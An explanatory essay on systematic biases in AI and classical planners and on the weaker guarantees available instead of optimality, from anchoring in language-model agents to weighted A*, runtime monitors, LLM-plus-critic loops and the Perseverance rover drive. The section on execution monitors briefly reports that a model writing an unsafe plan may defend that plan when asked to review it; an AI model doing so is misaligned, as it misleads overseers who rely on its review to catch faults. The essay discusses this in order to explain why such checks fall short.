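A one-sentence instruction restored nearly all the accuracy that GPT-5.6 Sol had lost because of the guess. Both instructions made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate, even though the first led it to open opposing evidence more often. Its difficulty was in weighing the evidence, so finding more of it didn't help. GLM-5, by contrast, became much more accurate with almost no change in what it opened. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, and an instruction that works for one model needs to be tested again on others.

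Training may also affect bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only one of eight models whose average bias score fell, from 0.393 to 0.293, when a neutral message came before the question. Weerasekara and colleagues attribute this to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. But this is one model from one company, and they did not compare it with a version trained differently.

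Users can also remove the source of the bias by leaving their own guess out of the question. If there are only a few relevant documents, they can put all of them in the prompt, which left no detectable order effect in nine of Xiao and Yu's ten models. Neither remedy would have changed the result in Last's study, where the models had all the documents from the start and nobody suggested an answer.

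### Wording, imitation or faulty reasoning?

A sceptic could object that these tests measure how models react to a prompt's wording, or how closely they imitate human writing, and show little about how well they reason.

Tests by Weerasekara and colleagues partly support the objection about wording. Adding a neutral message raised the average bias score in seven of the eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Adding a message therefore mattered more than whether the message was biased, and a score from an isolated question may not predict how a model behaves in a conversation.

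Their averages also ignore the sign of each score. A model that scores 0.4 in half the scenarios and −0.4 in the other half has an average size of 0.4, even though it leans neither way overall. By the usual definition, that is instability, not bias, and some of the reported bias may be instability of this kind.

In Xiao and Yu's anchoring tests, the documents were identical and only their order changed, so wording cannot explain the results. The answers mostly moved towards whatever came first. This is not clearly irrational, because search engines usually put better sources first, which makes trusting the top result a reasonable habit in ordinary use. The habit becomes a mistake when the order carries no information, but an agent often cannot tell when that is the case.

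Imitation of human text is a plausible cause of some biases, but simple imitation doesn't explain all the evidence. People's sense of responsibility affects whether they persist with a failing plan, while the models behaved much the same whoever had done the work. Weerasekara and colleagues also found no sign that models copy a user's bias within a conversation, for example by becoming more prone to anchoring after a user's message shows it.

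The bias would be harmful even if imitation fully explained it. A company whose agent picks a supplier because of the order of the search results loses the same amount of money whatever the cause. But the cause matters for choosing a remedy. If an agent favours a wrong answer because the user suggested it, the user can stop making suggestions, but that won't help an agent that misjudges the evidence on its own.

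## Could any planner with limited computing power be free of bias?

Some systematic errors come from a shortage of time, memory or information rather than from human writing. These errors can affect any planner, even one that never learned from people.

### Choosing what is good enough

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. His main example was satisficing, which means taking the first option that reaches an aspiration level. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who wants to win at least $5 and is choosing among seven gambles. If the second pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, that person can take it without looking at the remaining five.

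A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose each option is equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £100, examining one costs £2, and there is always another to examine. If the chooser already has an option worth r, examining another adds (100 − r)²/200 on average. That equals the £2 cost when r is 80, so the best rule is to take the first option worth at least £80. On average, this means examining five options and getting one worth £90, or £80 after costs. Always examining 20 options and taking the best would yield about £95 on average, but only £55 after costs.

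The rule favours options that come early. An option worth £85 is certain to be chosen if it comes first, but has only a 13 per cent chance if it comes tenth, because the search usually ends at one of the first nine. This is a systematic error compared with the ideal of choosing the best option on the list, but no other rule leaves the chooser with more money on average.

### The best program for the machine

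In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) wanted a more general theory than satisficing, which they thought described many real decision-makers well but gave designers too little guidance. A designer could sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but the theory did not address whether a completely different program would do better.

Under the traditional ideal of perfect rationality, an agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. This ignores the time needed to find that action. A chess program that searched every line to the end of the game would eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian note that it might take 10^50 times too long.

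Their alternative, bounded optimality, applies to programs instead of actions:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M

M is the machine, and L_M is the set of programs that can run on it. E is the set of environments the program may face, with a probability for each. V is the average value of the outcomes when program l runs on M in those environments, including any losses from slowness. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest V.

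Some program always meets this standard. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. Because that number is finite, at least one of them must have the best average result in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

The best program may not use the most accurate method. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three decision procedures, which take two, five and seven seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is at six seconds, the machine should use the five-second procedure. If the deadline comes at a random moment in the first ten seconds, the seven-second procedure has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time, so its average quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no combination of the three does better.

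### Anchoring as a reason to stop thinking

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people and call it resource rationality. For a single decision, the best mental strategy h is the one with the highest value of

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the thinking]

where E means the average over what might happen. The cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention.

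Anchoring is one of their main examples. Suppose a buyer who fully considered the evidence would estimate a machine's price at £100, but starts from £40 because that number came up first. Each round of thought halves the gap between the estimate and £100 and takes £5 worth of the buyer's time. Each pound of error in the final estimate costs the buyer £1.

The first three rounds reduce the error by £30, £15 and £7.50, so all three are worthwhile. A fourth would reduce it by only £3.75, so the buyer should stop at £92.50. A buyer who started from £160 should stop at £107.50. Both have thought for the right amount of time, but their estimates still differ because they started from different numbers.

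(The buyer can't know the exact gap in advance, but experience can show how much another round of thought usually helps.)

If each round of thinking cost only £1, two more rounds would be worthwhile, and the estimates would be about £98 and £102. More computing power therefore reduces this kind of anchoring but does not quite eliminate it.

Lieder and Griffiths report that many experiments on anchoring are consistent with people stopping at about the best point. But the theory doesn't fully explain why people start from a number they know is irrelevant when they could just as easily start from a typical price. It also doesn't show that the anchoring measured in language models has the same cause.

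People are not perfectly resource-rational either. Lieder and Griffiths cite studies of planning in which people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. In simple visual tasks, people gathered more information than was worthwhile.

### Moves that postpone bad news

Computers made systematic errors long before anyone trained them on human writing. Berliner (1973) named one of these errors the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*.

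A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game. It stops at a certain depth and scores each position it reaches, based largely on which pieces remain. Programs of the 1970s often searched a little further if captures were possible, to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange, but they ignored most other moves in this extra search.

Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the example of a program that searches three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. White can't save its bishop from Black's pawns. If the bishop retreats, Black traps it by advancing a pawn, and the program correctly finds that the bishop is lost.

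But White can first offer Black a pawn. If Black takes it and the bishop then retreats, the program has reached its limit of three moves. Black's next move would trap the bishop, but it isn't a capture, so the program doesn't examine it. The program therefore scores the bishop as safe and gives away the pawn. On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again.

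By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a bishop three and a rook five, so these two delays lose three points, as much as the doomed bishop is worth. Berliner had seen programs delay a loss this way for five or six moves in a row and turn a winning position into a hopeless one.

The error is systematic because it favours moves that push a loss beyond the search limit. It results from where the search stops and how the program scores the positions there. Berliner also described a "positive" horizon effect, in which a program takes a small advantage immediately because a larger one lies too far ahead.

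Searching two moves further catches some of these mistakes, but a longer threat can still lie beyond the new limit. Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" was not an adequate solution. Still, faster computers and better search methods have helped a great deal. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), an updated translation of a 1983 article, shows a position in which many early programs would have thrown away a win, but which modern programs solve in a second or two.

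Other planners can make the same mistake. A maintenance planner that looks only 12 months ahead may postpone a £10,000 repair until month 13, when the damage will cost £30,000 to fix. A* avoids this problem by searching all the way to the goal, but that can take far too long.

### The best-looking option disappoints

The optimizer's curse affects planners that choose between uncertain options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that option will on average turn out to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

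In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent random error drawn from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so each is as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the three is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. With more options, the highest estimate tends to be even further above zero.

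| Number of options | Chance that the highest estimate is too high | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 2.51 | 0 |

The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others, because luck then has less influence on the choice. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that if the true values of three options are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. If they are two units apart, it is 0.21. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, which were much too low.)

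This can produce something very like the planning fallacy without any human psychology. Suppose there are ten ways to carry out a project, and each would really take 20 weeks. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of four weeks. A planner that picks the shortest estimate will promise to finish in about 13.8 weeks and overrun by more than six. With 100 ways to choose from, it will promise about ten weeks and take twice as long. A planner that searches more thoroughly therefore makes a less accurate promise. (Real plans often share steps, and so share errors, which makes the effect smaller.)

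The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the choice may still be sensible. If all the options are equally uncertain, the one with the highest estimate may well be the best bet, and only its predicted value is wrong. But that error can lead to a bad decision later. If ten projects are all worthless but the highest estimate among them is 1.54, a manager may choose that project over an alternative certain to be worth 1.

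### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value that such options typically have. If the true values of similar options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, the adjusted estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (original estimate − m)

In the first example, every option is worth zero, so both m and τ are zero. The formula then sets every estimate to zero, which is correct.

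Suppose instead that the true values and the errors each have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The formula then halves every estimate. The highest of ten estimates now averages 2.18, but that option's true value averages 1.09, so halving the estimate removes the disappointment.

The adjustment can also change the decision if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose projects of a certain kind save £5 million on average, with a standard deviation of £2 million. Project A has a rough savings estimate of £10 million, with a standard error of £4 million. Project B has a careful estimate of £8 million, with a standard error of £1 million. After adjustment, the estimates are £6 million for A and £7.4 million for B, so B is the better choice.

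To make the right adjustment, the planner has to know how good such options usually are, how much they vary and how accurate its estimates are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the result may be biased if the planner gets the distribution of true values wrong. Suppose it assumes the true values have a standard deviation of 1, when the correct figure is 0.5. It will still halve the highest of ten estimates, from 1.72 to 0.86, but the option will really be worth only 0.34 on average. If the correct figure is 2, the planner will be too pessimistic.

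A planner can estimate the distribution of true values from the options themselves. If the options' estimated values vary much more than their errors can explain, the true values probably vary a lot too. This works best with many comparable options. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this general kind for online experiments. It reports that the method reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when some of the method's assumptions were badly wrong. A planner for a new type of project has much less data for this estimate, however fast its computer is.

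Shrinking the estimates makes them correct on average for the chosen option, but it also creates a new bias by making them too low for options that are unusually good. In the example where the formula halves every estimate, an option truly worth 2 gets an adjusted estimate of 1 on average. The original estimates were correct on average for each option, although they were too high for the one chosen.

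### Can anyone find the best feasible program?

Some program must be bounded-optimal, but finding it can be as hard as the problems it is supposed to solve. Suppose a machine will face only one planning task and has to answer "solvable" or "unsolvable" immediately. The best possible program is a very short one that prints either "solvable" or "unsolvable". To find out which it should print, the designer has to decide whether a plan exists, a problem that is PSPACE-complete in general.

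The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, whose work Lieder and Griffiths cite, has raised a similar problem for theories of human thought. A theory can't be realistic if it implies that people compute exact solutions to intractable problems. Looking for the best program instead of the best action may not avoid this problem, since finding the best program may also be intractable.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to find the best strategy each time they make a decision, because evolution, childhood development and experience have already done much of the searching. Similarly, developers can spend months searching for a good AI program, which users can then run millions of times. But neither evolution nor training is guaranteed to find the best program. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, and say that even a resource-rational mind may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics".

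A planner could also decide how much to think as it goes along. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe Shlomo Zilberstein's proposal to make this choice optimally, because bounded optimality is so difficult to achieve. But Russell and Subramanian had already objected that deciding how to think is often harder than the original decision. A simple rule, such as a limit on search depth, avoids this difficulty but can bring back the horizon effect.

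### Can any error be called rational?

A second objection is that resource rationality can excuse almost any answer if the theorist chooses the cost of thinking after seeing the answer. In the anchoring example, stopping at £92.50 is rational if a round of thought costs £5, and stopping at £70, after a single round, is rational if it costs £20.

Lieder and Griffiths' method lets researchers revise their assumptions about mental effort and limits, and try again, if a model's predictions don't match people's behavior. They say these assumptions should rest on evidence, and they present the theory as a way to generate hypotheses about how people think rather than a new standard for judging people.

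The theory becomes testable if researchers decide in advance how heavily to weigh the time and effort of thinking, or if they predict how behavior will change. For example, it predicts that people will think more carefully when more money is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments in which people chose repeatedly between two options that paid out at random. With low stakes, people tended to choose each option about as often as it paid out. As the stakes rose, they moved towards always choosing the better one. These results support the general theory, but don't show that every bias is an efficient use of limited resources.

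The objection is weaker for machines, because engineers can measure how much time, memory and energy a program uses. They can also disprove a claim that an error is unavoidable by finding a better program for the same machine. For example, a user's wrong guess could mislead GPT-5.6 Sol, but Xiao and Yu largely fixed the problem with a one-sentence instruction, so limited computing power had not made the error inevitable.

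### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Limited computing power doesn't make every judgment biased. To estimate a plan's average cost over a billion possible scenarios, a program can average the cost over 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The estimate will usually be slightly wrong, but the errors average out to zero over repeated samples. Bias can arise when the planner uses many such estimates to choose a plan, or takes a shortcut whose errors tend to go in one direction.

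A planner is unbiased in the ideal sense if its judgments do not differ systematically from those that unlimited computation would produce from the same evidence. A planner with limited computing power can meet this standard on tasks it can solve exactly, and for some individual estimates. No known method meets it on every task within a useful time, except by declining to answer the hard ones.

A planner is unbiased in the feasible sense if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. Such a planner may still favour early options or stay too close to its first estimate. These tendencies are biases in the ideal sense, but removing them would make the planner perform worse on average.

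Researchers can test a planner for ideal bias by comparing its answers with exact solutions to smaller tasks, though it may behave differently on larger ones. They can disprove a claim of feasible optimality by finding a better program within the same computing limits, but to prove the claim they would have to rule out every alternative.

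## Which weaker guarantees exist, and what do they justify?

Most users need to know whether a plan will work, how much it might waste, or how often the planner will fail, but they don't need the best possible plan or program. Several weaker guarantees address these questions, and at least one is often available when optimality can't be proved.

### Plans that are certain to be valid

The most basic guarantee is a validator's confirmation that a plan is valid. It is easy to obtain, but it is worthless if the domain description is wrong. It also doesn't limit how far the plan is from optimal, so a validator accepts both the six-step and the ten-step plans for the three-block problem.

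A validator checks one plan at a time, so the user learns only afterwards whether the planner has succeeded. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) obtained a guarantee in advance for whole domains. For 12 of 13 standard domains, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to solve every task and proved in Lean that the program's plans are always valid. People still had to specify which tasks the proof should cover.

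In the Spanner domain, for example, a worker can walk only one way along a path to a gate and needs a separate spanner for each loose nut there. Picking up every spanner on the way and using a different one for each nut always works. With ten spanners and four nuts, however, the worker picks up six unneeded spanners, so the plan is valid but six actions too long.

### A limit on the extra cost

A suboptimality bound guarantees that a plan costs at most a stated multiple of the optimal cost. The most popular way to get one is weighted A*, which Ira Pohl introduced in 1970. It works like A*, except that it multiplies the search heuristic's estimate by a weight W greater than 1:

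priority = g(s) + W × h(s)

As in A*, g(s) is the cost so far, h(s) is the estimated remaining cost, and the search explores the state with the lowest priority value first.

Suppose one state takes 40 steps to reach and is an estimated 10 steps from the goal, while another takes 10 steps to reach and is an estimated 38 steps from the goal. A* explores the second state first because its total is lower, at 48 rather than 50. Weighted A* with a weight of 1.2 multiplies the estimates by 1.2, which makes the totals 52 and 55.6, so it explores the state nearer the goal first. *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) explains that this preference for states near the goal usually leads to a plan much sooner.

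If the heuristic is admissible, the plan's cost U is at most W times the optimal cost C*.

1. Until the search ends, its list of unexplored states includes some state y on an optimal plan, which it has reached at the lowest possible cost. The heuristic never overestimates, so g(y) + h(y) ≤ C*.
2. A goal state has no remaining cost, so its priority value is U. The search chose it ahead of y, so U ≤ g(y) + W × h(y).
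3. W is greater than 1, so g(y) + W × h(y) ≤ W × (g(y) + h(y)) ≤ W × C*.

If weighted A* with a weight of 1.2 returns a plan that costs 120, an optimal plan costs at least 120/1.2 = 100. The returned plan may itself be optimal, since the bound rules out only plans that cost less than 100. *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics* (2025) extends the proof to searches that run from the start and the goal at the same time.

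In a small task, a bound on a plan's cost relative to the optimum can prove that the plan is optimal. Every plan for the three-block problem has an even number of actions, because the hand has to put down whatever it lifts. If weighted A* with a weight of 1.2 returns the six-action plan, the shortest plan has at least 6/1.2 = 5 actions, and because the number must be even, it has six.

The proof fails if the heuristic can overestimate. It also fails if several processors search at once, because they don't explore states in strict order of priority. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014) notes that a parallel search must explore or rule out all remaining states before it can guarantee the bound.

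The bound may be much too pessimistic even when it holds. Many researchers believe it usually is, although *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (2019) found little published data on this. That paper proposes calculating a tighter bound after the search has finished.

A simple way to do this is to use the states still on the list. Any cheaper plan must pass through one of them, so if the lowest value of g + h among them is 112, no plan costs less than 112. A plan that costs 120 is then at most about 7 per cent above the optimum, rather than 20.

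*Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) describes focal search, which uses this lowest total while it is still searching. It may explore any state whose total is at most W times the lowest. If the lowest total is 100 and W is 1.2, every state with a total of up to 120 is eligible. The program can choose among these states by any rule, even an unreliable one, and the bound still holds.

### Better plans while time remains

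An anytime planner finds a first plan quickly, then looks for better ones until the user stops it. Goebel and Zips describe LAMA, an anytime planner, as a series of searches that starts with greedy ones, which use only the estimated remaining cost, and then moves on to weighted A*. LAMA's estimates can be too high, so it gives no bound on how much worse than optimal its plans can be.

If an anytime planner also keeps a lower bound on the optimal cost, the user can see how much the current plan could still improve. The table shows a hypothetical run.

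| Time | Best plan so far | Lower bound | Plan exceeds the optimum by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 150 | 90 | 67% |
| 10 minutes | 126 | 100 | 26% |
| 1 hour | 120 | 108 | 11% |
| 5 hours | 115 | 112 | 3% |

These figures help the user decide when to stop. After an hour, further searching can save at most 12. If waiting longer would cost more than that, the user should take the plan.

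Rintanen's airport result gives the same kind of guarantee. It consists of a plan of 85 time steps and a proof that no plan of 65 exists, so the plan is at most 29 per cent longer than necessary.

A plan can be good even when the gap between its cost and the lower bound is wide. In Gripper, for example, optimal plans are easy to find but hard to prove optimal. An anytime planner may also have no plan when time runs out. If prices change during a five-hour search, both the plan's cost and the lower bound may be out of date.

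### 300 trials without a failure

A language model that writes a plan directly doesn't produce a lower bound, but users can still measure how often it fails. A planner that fails on 1 per cent of tasks has about a 4.9 per cent chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure. If a planner completes 300 such tasks without a failure, users can therefore put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on its failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

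(The 95 per cent describes the test. It does not mean that this particular planner has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. Among planners that fail at least 1 per cent of the time, fewer than one in 20 would get through 300 trials without a failure.)

If a system has no failures in n trials, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A single failure in 300 trials raises that limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once in a million tasks, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

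A limit on a model's failure rate, estimated from tests, applies only to tasks of the same kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 Spanner tasks in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, which puts its failure rate on similar Spanner tasks below about 6.4 per cent, but it failed 30 of the 45 Sokoban tasks.

Repeating tasks also weakens the evidence. If 300 trials consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model gives much the same answer each time it attempts a task, the test is closer to 30 trials, and the limit is then almost 10 per cent.

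Choosing among several models has a similar effect to the optimizer's curse. If a company tests ten models on 300 tasks each, and every model has a 1 per cent failure rate, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will pass all 300. The company should test the chosen model again on new tasks, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

The tester also has to recognise failures. A validator can do this for PDDL plans, but a bad plan in ordinary language may look like a success.

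### Rules enforced during execution

Engineers can also limit what a machine does, whatever its plan contains. A separate program, called a monitor, checks each action just before the machine carries it out and blocks any action that breaks a rule. After a block, the planner makes a new plan from the current state. For instance, a monitor can keep a lift still while a door is open, even if the plan's next step is to move.

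This guarantee holds for any planner, provided the sensors are accurate, the rules are right and the monitor acts early enough. A robot that travels at two metres per second and can slow down by one metre per second every second needs two metres to stop. To keep it at least half a metre from people, the monitor must brake when someone is 2.5 metres away, or sooner if that person is walking towards the robot.

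A safe alternative action must also be available. Stopping is an option for a lift between floors but not for an aircraft in flight. Preventing harm also doesn't guarantee reaching the goal, since a robot that never moves may break no rules.

Replanning helps when the world differs from the planner's description of it. If the hand drops a block, the planner can start again from the new arrangement. But replanning can't undo an irreversible mistake. In the Spanner domain, a worker who walks past the last spanner without picking it up can't go back for it.

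Some developers use a language model to check another model's plans, but only a monitor with exact rules can give a formal guarantee. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control such agents, reports a language-model checker that detected up to 90 per cent of faults, which is useful but still leaves at least one in ten undetected. The survey also warns that a model that writes an unsafe plan may justify the plan when asked to review it.

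### Pairing a language model with a checker

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a general way to use unreliable models safely. The language model suggests a plan, and separate programs called critics check it. If a critic finds a mistake, the system sends the criticism back to the model and asks for another plan. This repeats until a plan passes every check or the system reaches a set limit on rounds.

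Like any pairing of a model with a validator, such a system is sound if its critics are, but it is not complete.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall success rate was 68 per cent in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues. If every task had that chance of success and each try were independent, three tries would all fail only 0.32³ = 3.3 per cent of the time, so the validator would have a valid plan to accept for about 97 per cent of tasks.

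But failures cluster on hard tasks, such as those in Sokoban. Cubing the model's failure rate in each of the eight domains and averaging the results gives a failure rate of 9 per cent after three tries, and so a success rate of 91 per cent, not 97. This calculation assumes that all tasks within a domain are equally hard, but larger tasks are usually harder. If the model always solved the same 68 per cent of tasks and never solved the rest, retries would add nothing. The true figure probably lies between 68 and 91 per cent, but nobody has measured it, because the model had only one try at each task.

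*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated rounds on four kinds of scheduling task. The last column of the table shows what ten independent attempts would achieve if every task were equally hard.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Up to ten rounds with critics | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel plans | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% | 58% |
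| Detailed travel plans | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% | 37% |
| Trips between cities | GPT-4o | 3.4% | 40.0% | 29% |
| Trips between cities | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.4% | 47.0% | 99% |
| Meetings with friends | GPT-4o | 49.1% | 59.8% | 99.9% |
| Meetings with friends | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.1% | 69.5% | over 99.9% |
| Shared calendars | GPT-4o | 56.1% | 83.3% | over 99.9% |
| Shared calendars | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.9% | 88.8% | over 99.9% |

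The success rates are out of date, but the pattern is informative. In seven of the eight cases, ten rounds achieved much less than ten independent attempts would have, partly because the models ran at their least random setting, so a new attempt was likely to resemble the last one. On trips between cities, GPT-4o did better than independent attempts would have, presumably because the critics' comments helped it correct its mistakes.

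How the system asks for another plan also matters. The smaller GPT-4o mini solved 61.6 per cent of the calendar tasks with the standard method and 87.4 per cent when asked for several schedules in each round. Specific criticism worked consistently better than telling the model only that its schedule was wrong.

The critics can themselves be wrong, rejecting good plans or accepting bad ones. The original calendar benchmark accepted only one answer for each task, although some tasks had several correct ones, and Gundawar and colleagues corrected this. The goal of the meeting tasks was to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only that the planned meetings could take place. A plan could therefore pass and still leave out friends the traveller had time to see.

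### Search heuristics written by language models

A language model can also help a classical planner without writing any plans. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write search heuristics as short Python programs. For each domain, a model wrote 25 candidates, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. A classical planner then used that heuristic to decide which states to explore first.

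Because the search is sound, every plan it finds is valid, however bad the heuristic is. A poor heuristic can slow the search down, and the planner may run out of time. The planner can also miss a solution if the heuristic wrongly marks a state as a dead end and the planner discards it.

The planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks with heuristics generated by DeepSeek-R1 and 243 with FF, a standard heuristic. A much faster planner solved 324 with the best traditional heuristic. Many test tasks were far larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. Generating all the DeepSeek-R1 heuristics cost about six dollars. In Floortile, however, the planner solved four tasks with them and ten with FF.

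These heuristics don't guarantee optimal plans, or even a limit on plan length, because they can overestimate the number of actions needed. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for the blocks world adds one for each misplaced block and two for every block on top of it, so it counts the same obstacle repeatedly. Reversing a tower of ten blocks takes only 20 actions, but the heuristic estimates about 100.

*LeanPlan* removes this weakness by requiring a proof. A language model writes both the heuristic and a proof that the heuristic is admissible, and Lean checks the proof. It has to establish two facts:

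- The estimate is zero in every goal state.
- No action reduces the estimate by more than the action costs.

Together, these conditions ensure the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. If a plan costs eight, its actions can reduce the estimate by at most eight in total. The estimate ends at zero, so it can't have started above eight.

The heuristic for Miconic, the lift domain, adds two for each waiting passenger (one to get in and one to get out), one for each passenger already in the lift, and one for each floor other than the current one where the lift has to stop. Suppose the lift is at floor 1 with one passenger bound for floor 5, and two people are waiting at floor 3, one bound for floor 5 and the other for floor 2. The estimate is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, which equals the cost of the best plan.

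GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a proof for all 13 domains in the study, at an average cost of about $17 each. With five minutes for each task, the resulting planner found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. Most of this lead comes from the Spanner domain, without which the totals are 209 and 191. Scorpion solved more tasks in four of the ten competition domains.

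The proofs rely on assumptions about the tasks, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. The planner checks these assumptions first and rejects any task that breaks them, as it did with three of the 1,170 test tasks. The same checks revealed an error in a competition training task, where a floor tile was both occupied and free. The method currently covers only tasks where every action costs the same, and it can't prove that a task has no solution.

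*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that needs no new proof for each domain. A language model writes a program that chooses which facts to keep in simplified versions of a task. An established method turns the costs of solving these simplified tasks into an admissible heuristic, so the plan remains optimal even if a bad choice slows the search.

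A language model can also leave the search entirely to a classical planner. In one experiment in *SokoBench* (2026), models wrote the starting state and goal of Sokoban puzzles in PDDL, using a domain description that people had written and checked. A classical planner then looked for the optimal plan. This was considerably slower than letting the models solve the puzzles themselves, and the guarantee applied only to the puzzle as the model had written it.

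### A planned drive on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, a language model. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (Jet Propulsion Laboratory [JPL], 2026) describes how JPL, which manages the rover, prepared the routes. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, then chose a series of waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions.

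A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can correct a mistake in time. Mistakes can also be permanent. In 2009, an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in soft sand and never got out.

JPL engineers therefore ran Claude's commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, they also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples more clearly, so the rover's drivers divided the route more finely. The rover's own navigation system also steers around obstacles between waypoints.

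JPL says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which seems to refer to Claude's draft rather than the final version. Neither account describes the routes as optimal.

Two successful drives are also very little evidence of reliability. By the same calculation as for 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 78 per cent. JPL's confidence in the routes had to come mainly from the simulation and the review. The practical benefit is speed. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve their route-planning time.

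### Advice to avoid a collision

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored its development, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to succeed the system that airliners already carry. It doesn't use a language model, and most of its planning took place before any aircraft used it.

The designers described an encounter between two aircraft with a few numbers, including their difference in height, how fast each is climbing or descending, and the time left before they come close. They added probabilities for how the aircraft might move next, and penalties for near collisions, alerts and changes of advice. A computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. In flight, the system estimates the situation and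 looks up the expected penalties in a table.

Such a table is optimal for the designers' probabilities and penalties, apart from small errors caused by dividing continuous quantities into steps. But optimal advice is not always safe. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert. An alert is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a near collision by more than one in 10,000, so the optimal table omits alerts that would reduce it by less.

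In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved which advice is safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move, then compared their results with a version of ACAS X that was still in development. In some cases, the system's advice conflicted with the proof. Engineers also tested ACAS X on large numbers of simulated encounters based on radar recordings. These simulations estimate how often the advice fails in typical traffic, but they can miss rare dangerous cases that the proof can reveal.

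### Matching guarantees to uses

The right guarantee depends on what a bad plan would cost and on how well people can describe the task.

| Use | Suitable guarantee | What it justifies | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery routing | A validated route and a lower bound on the cost | Using the route once further search could save too little to matter | Whether the travel times are right |
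| A rover drive | A simulated and reviewed route, with obstacle avoidance during the drive | Sending that particular route | Whether the ground matches the images, and whether a better route exists |
| A procurement strategy with no formal description | Checks on individual parts, and limits on spending | Treating the plan as one proposal among several | Whether the strategy is a good one |

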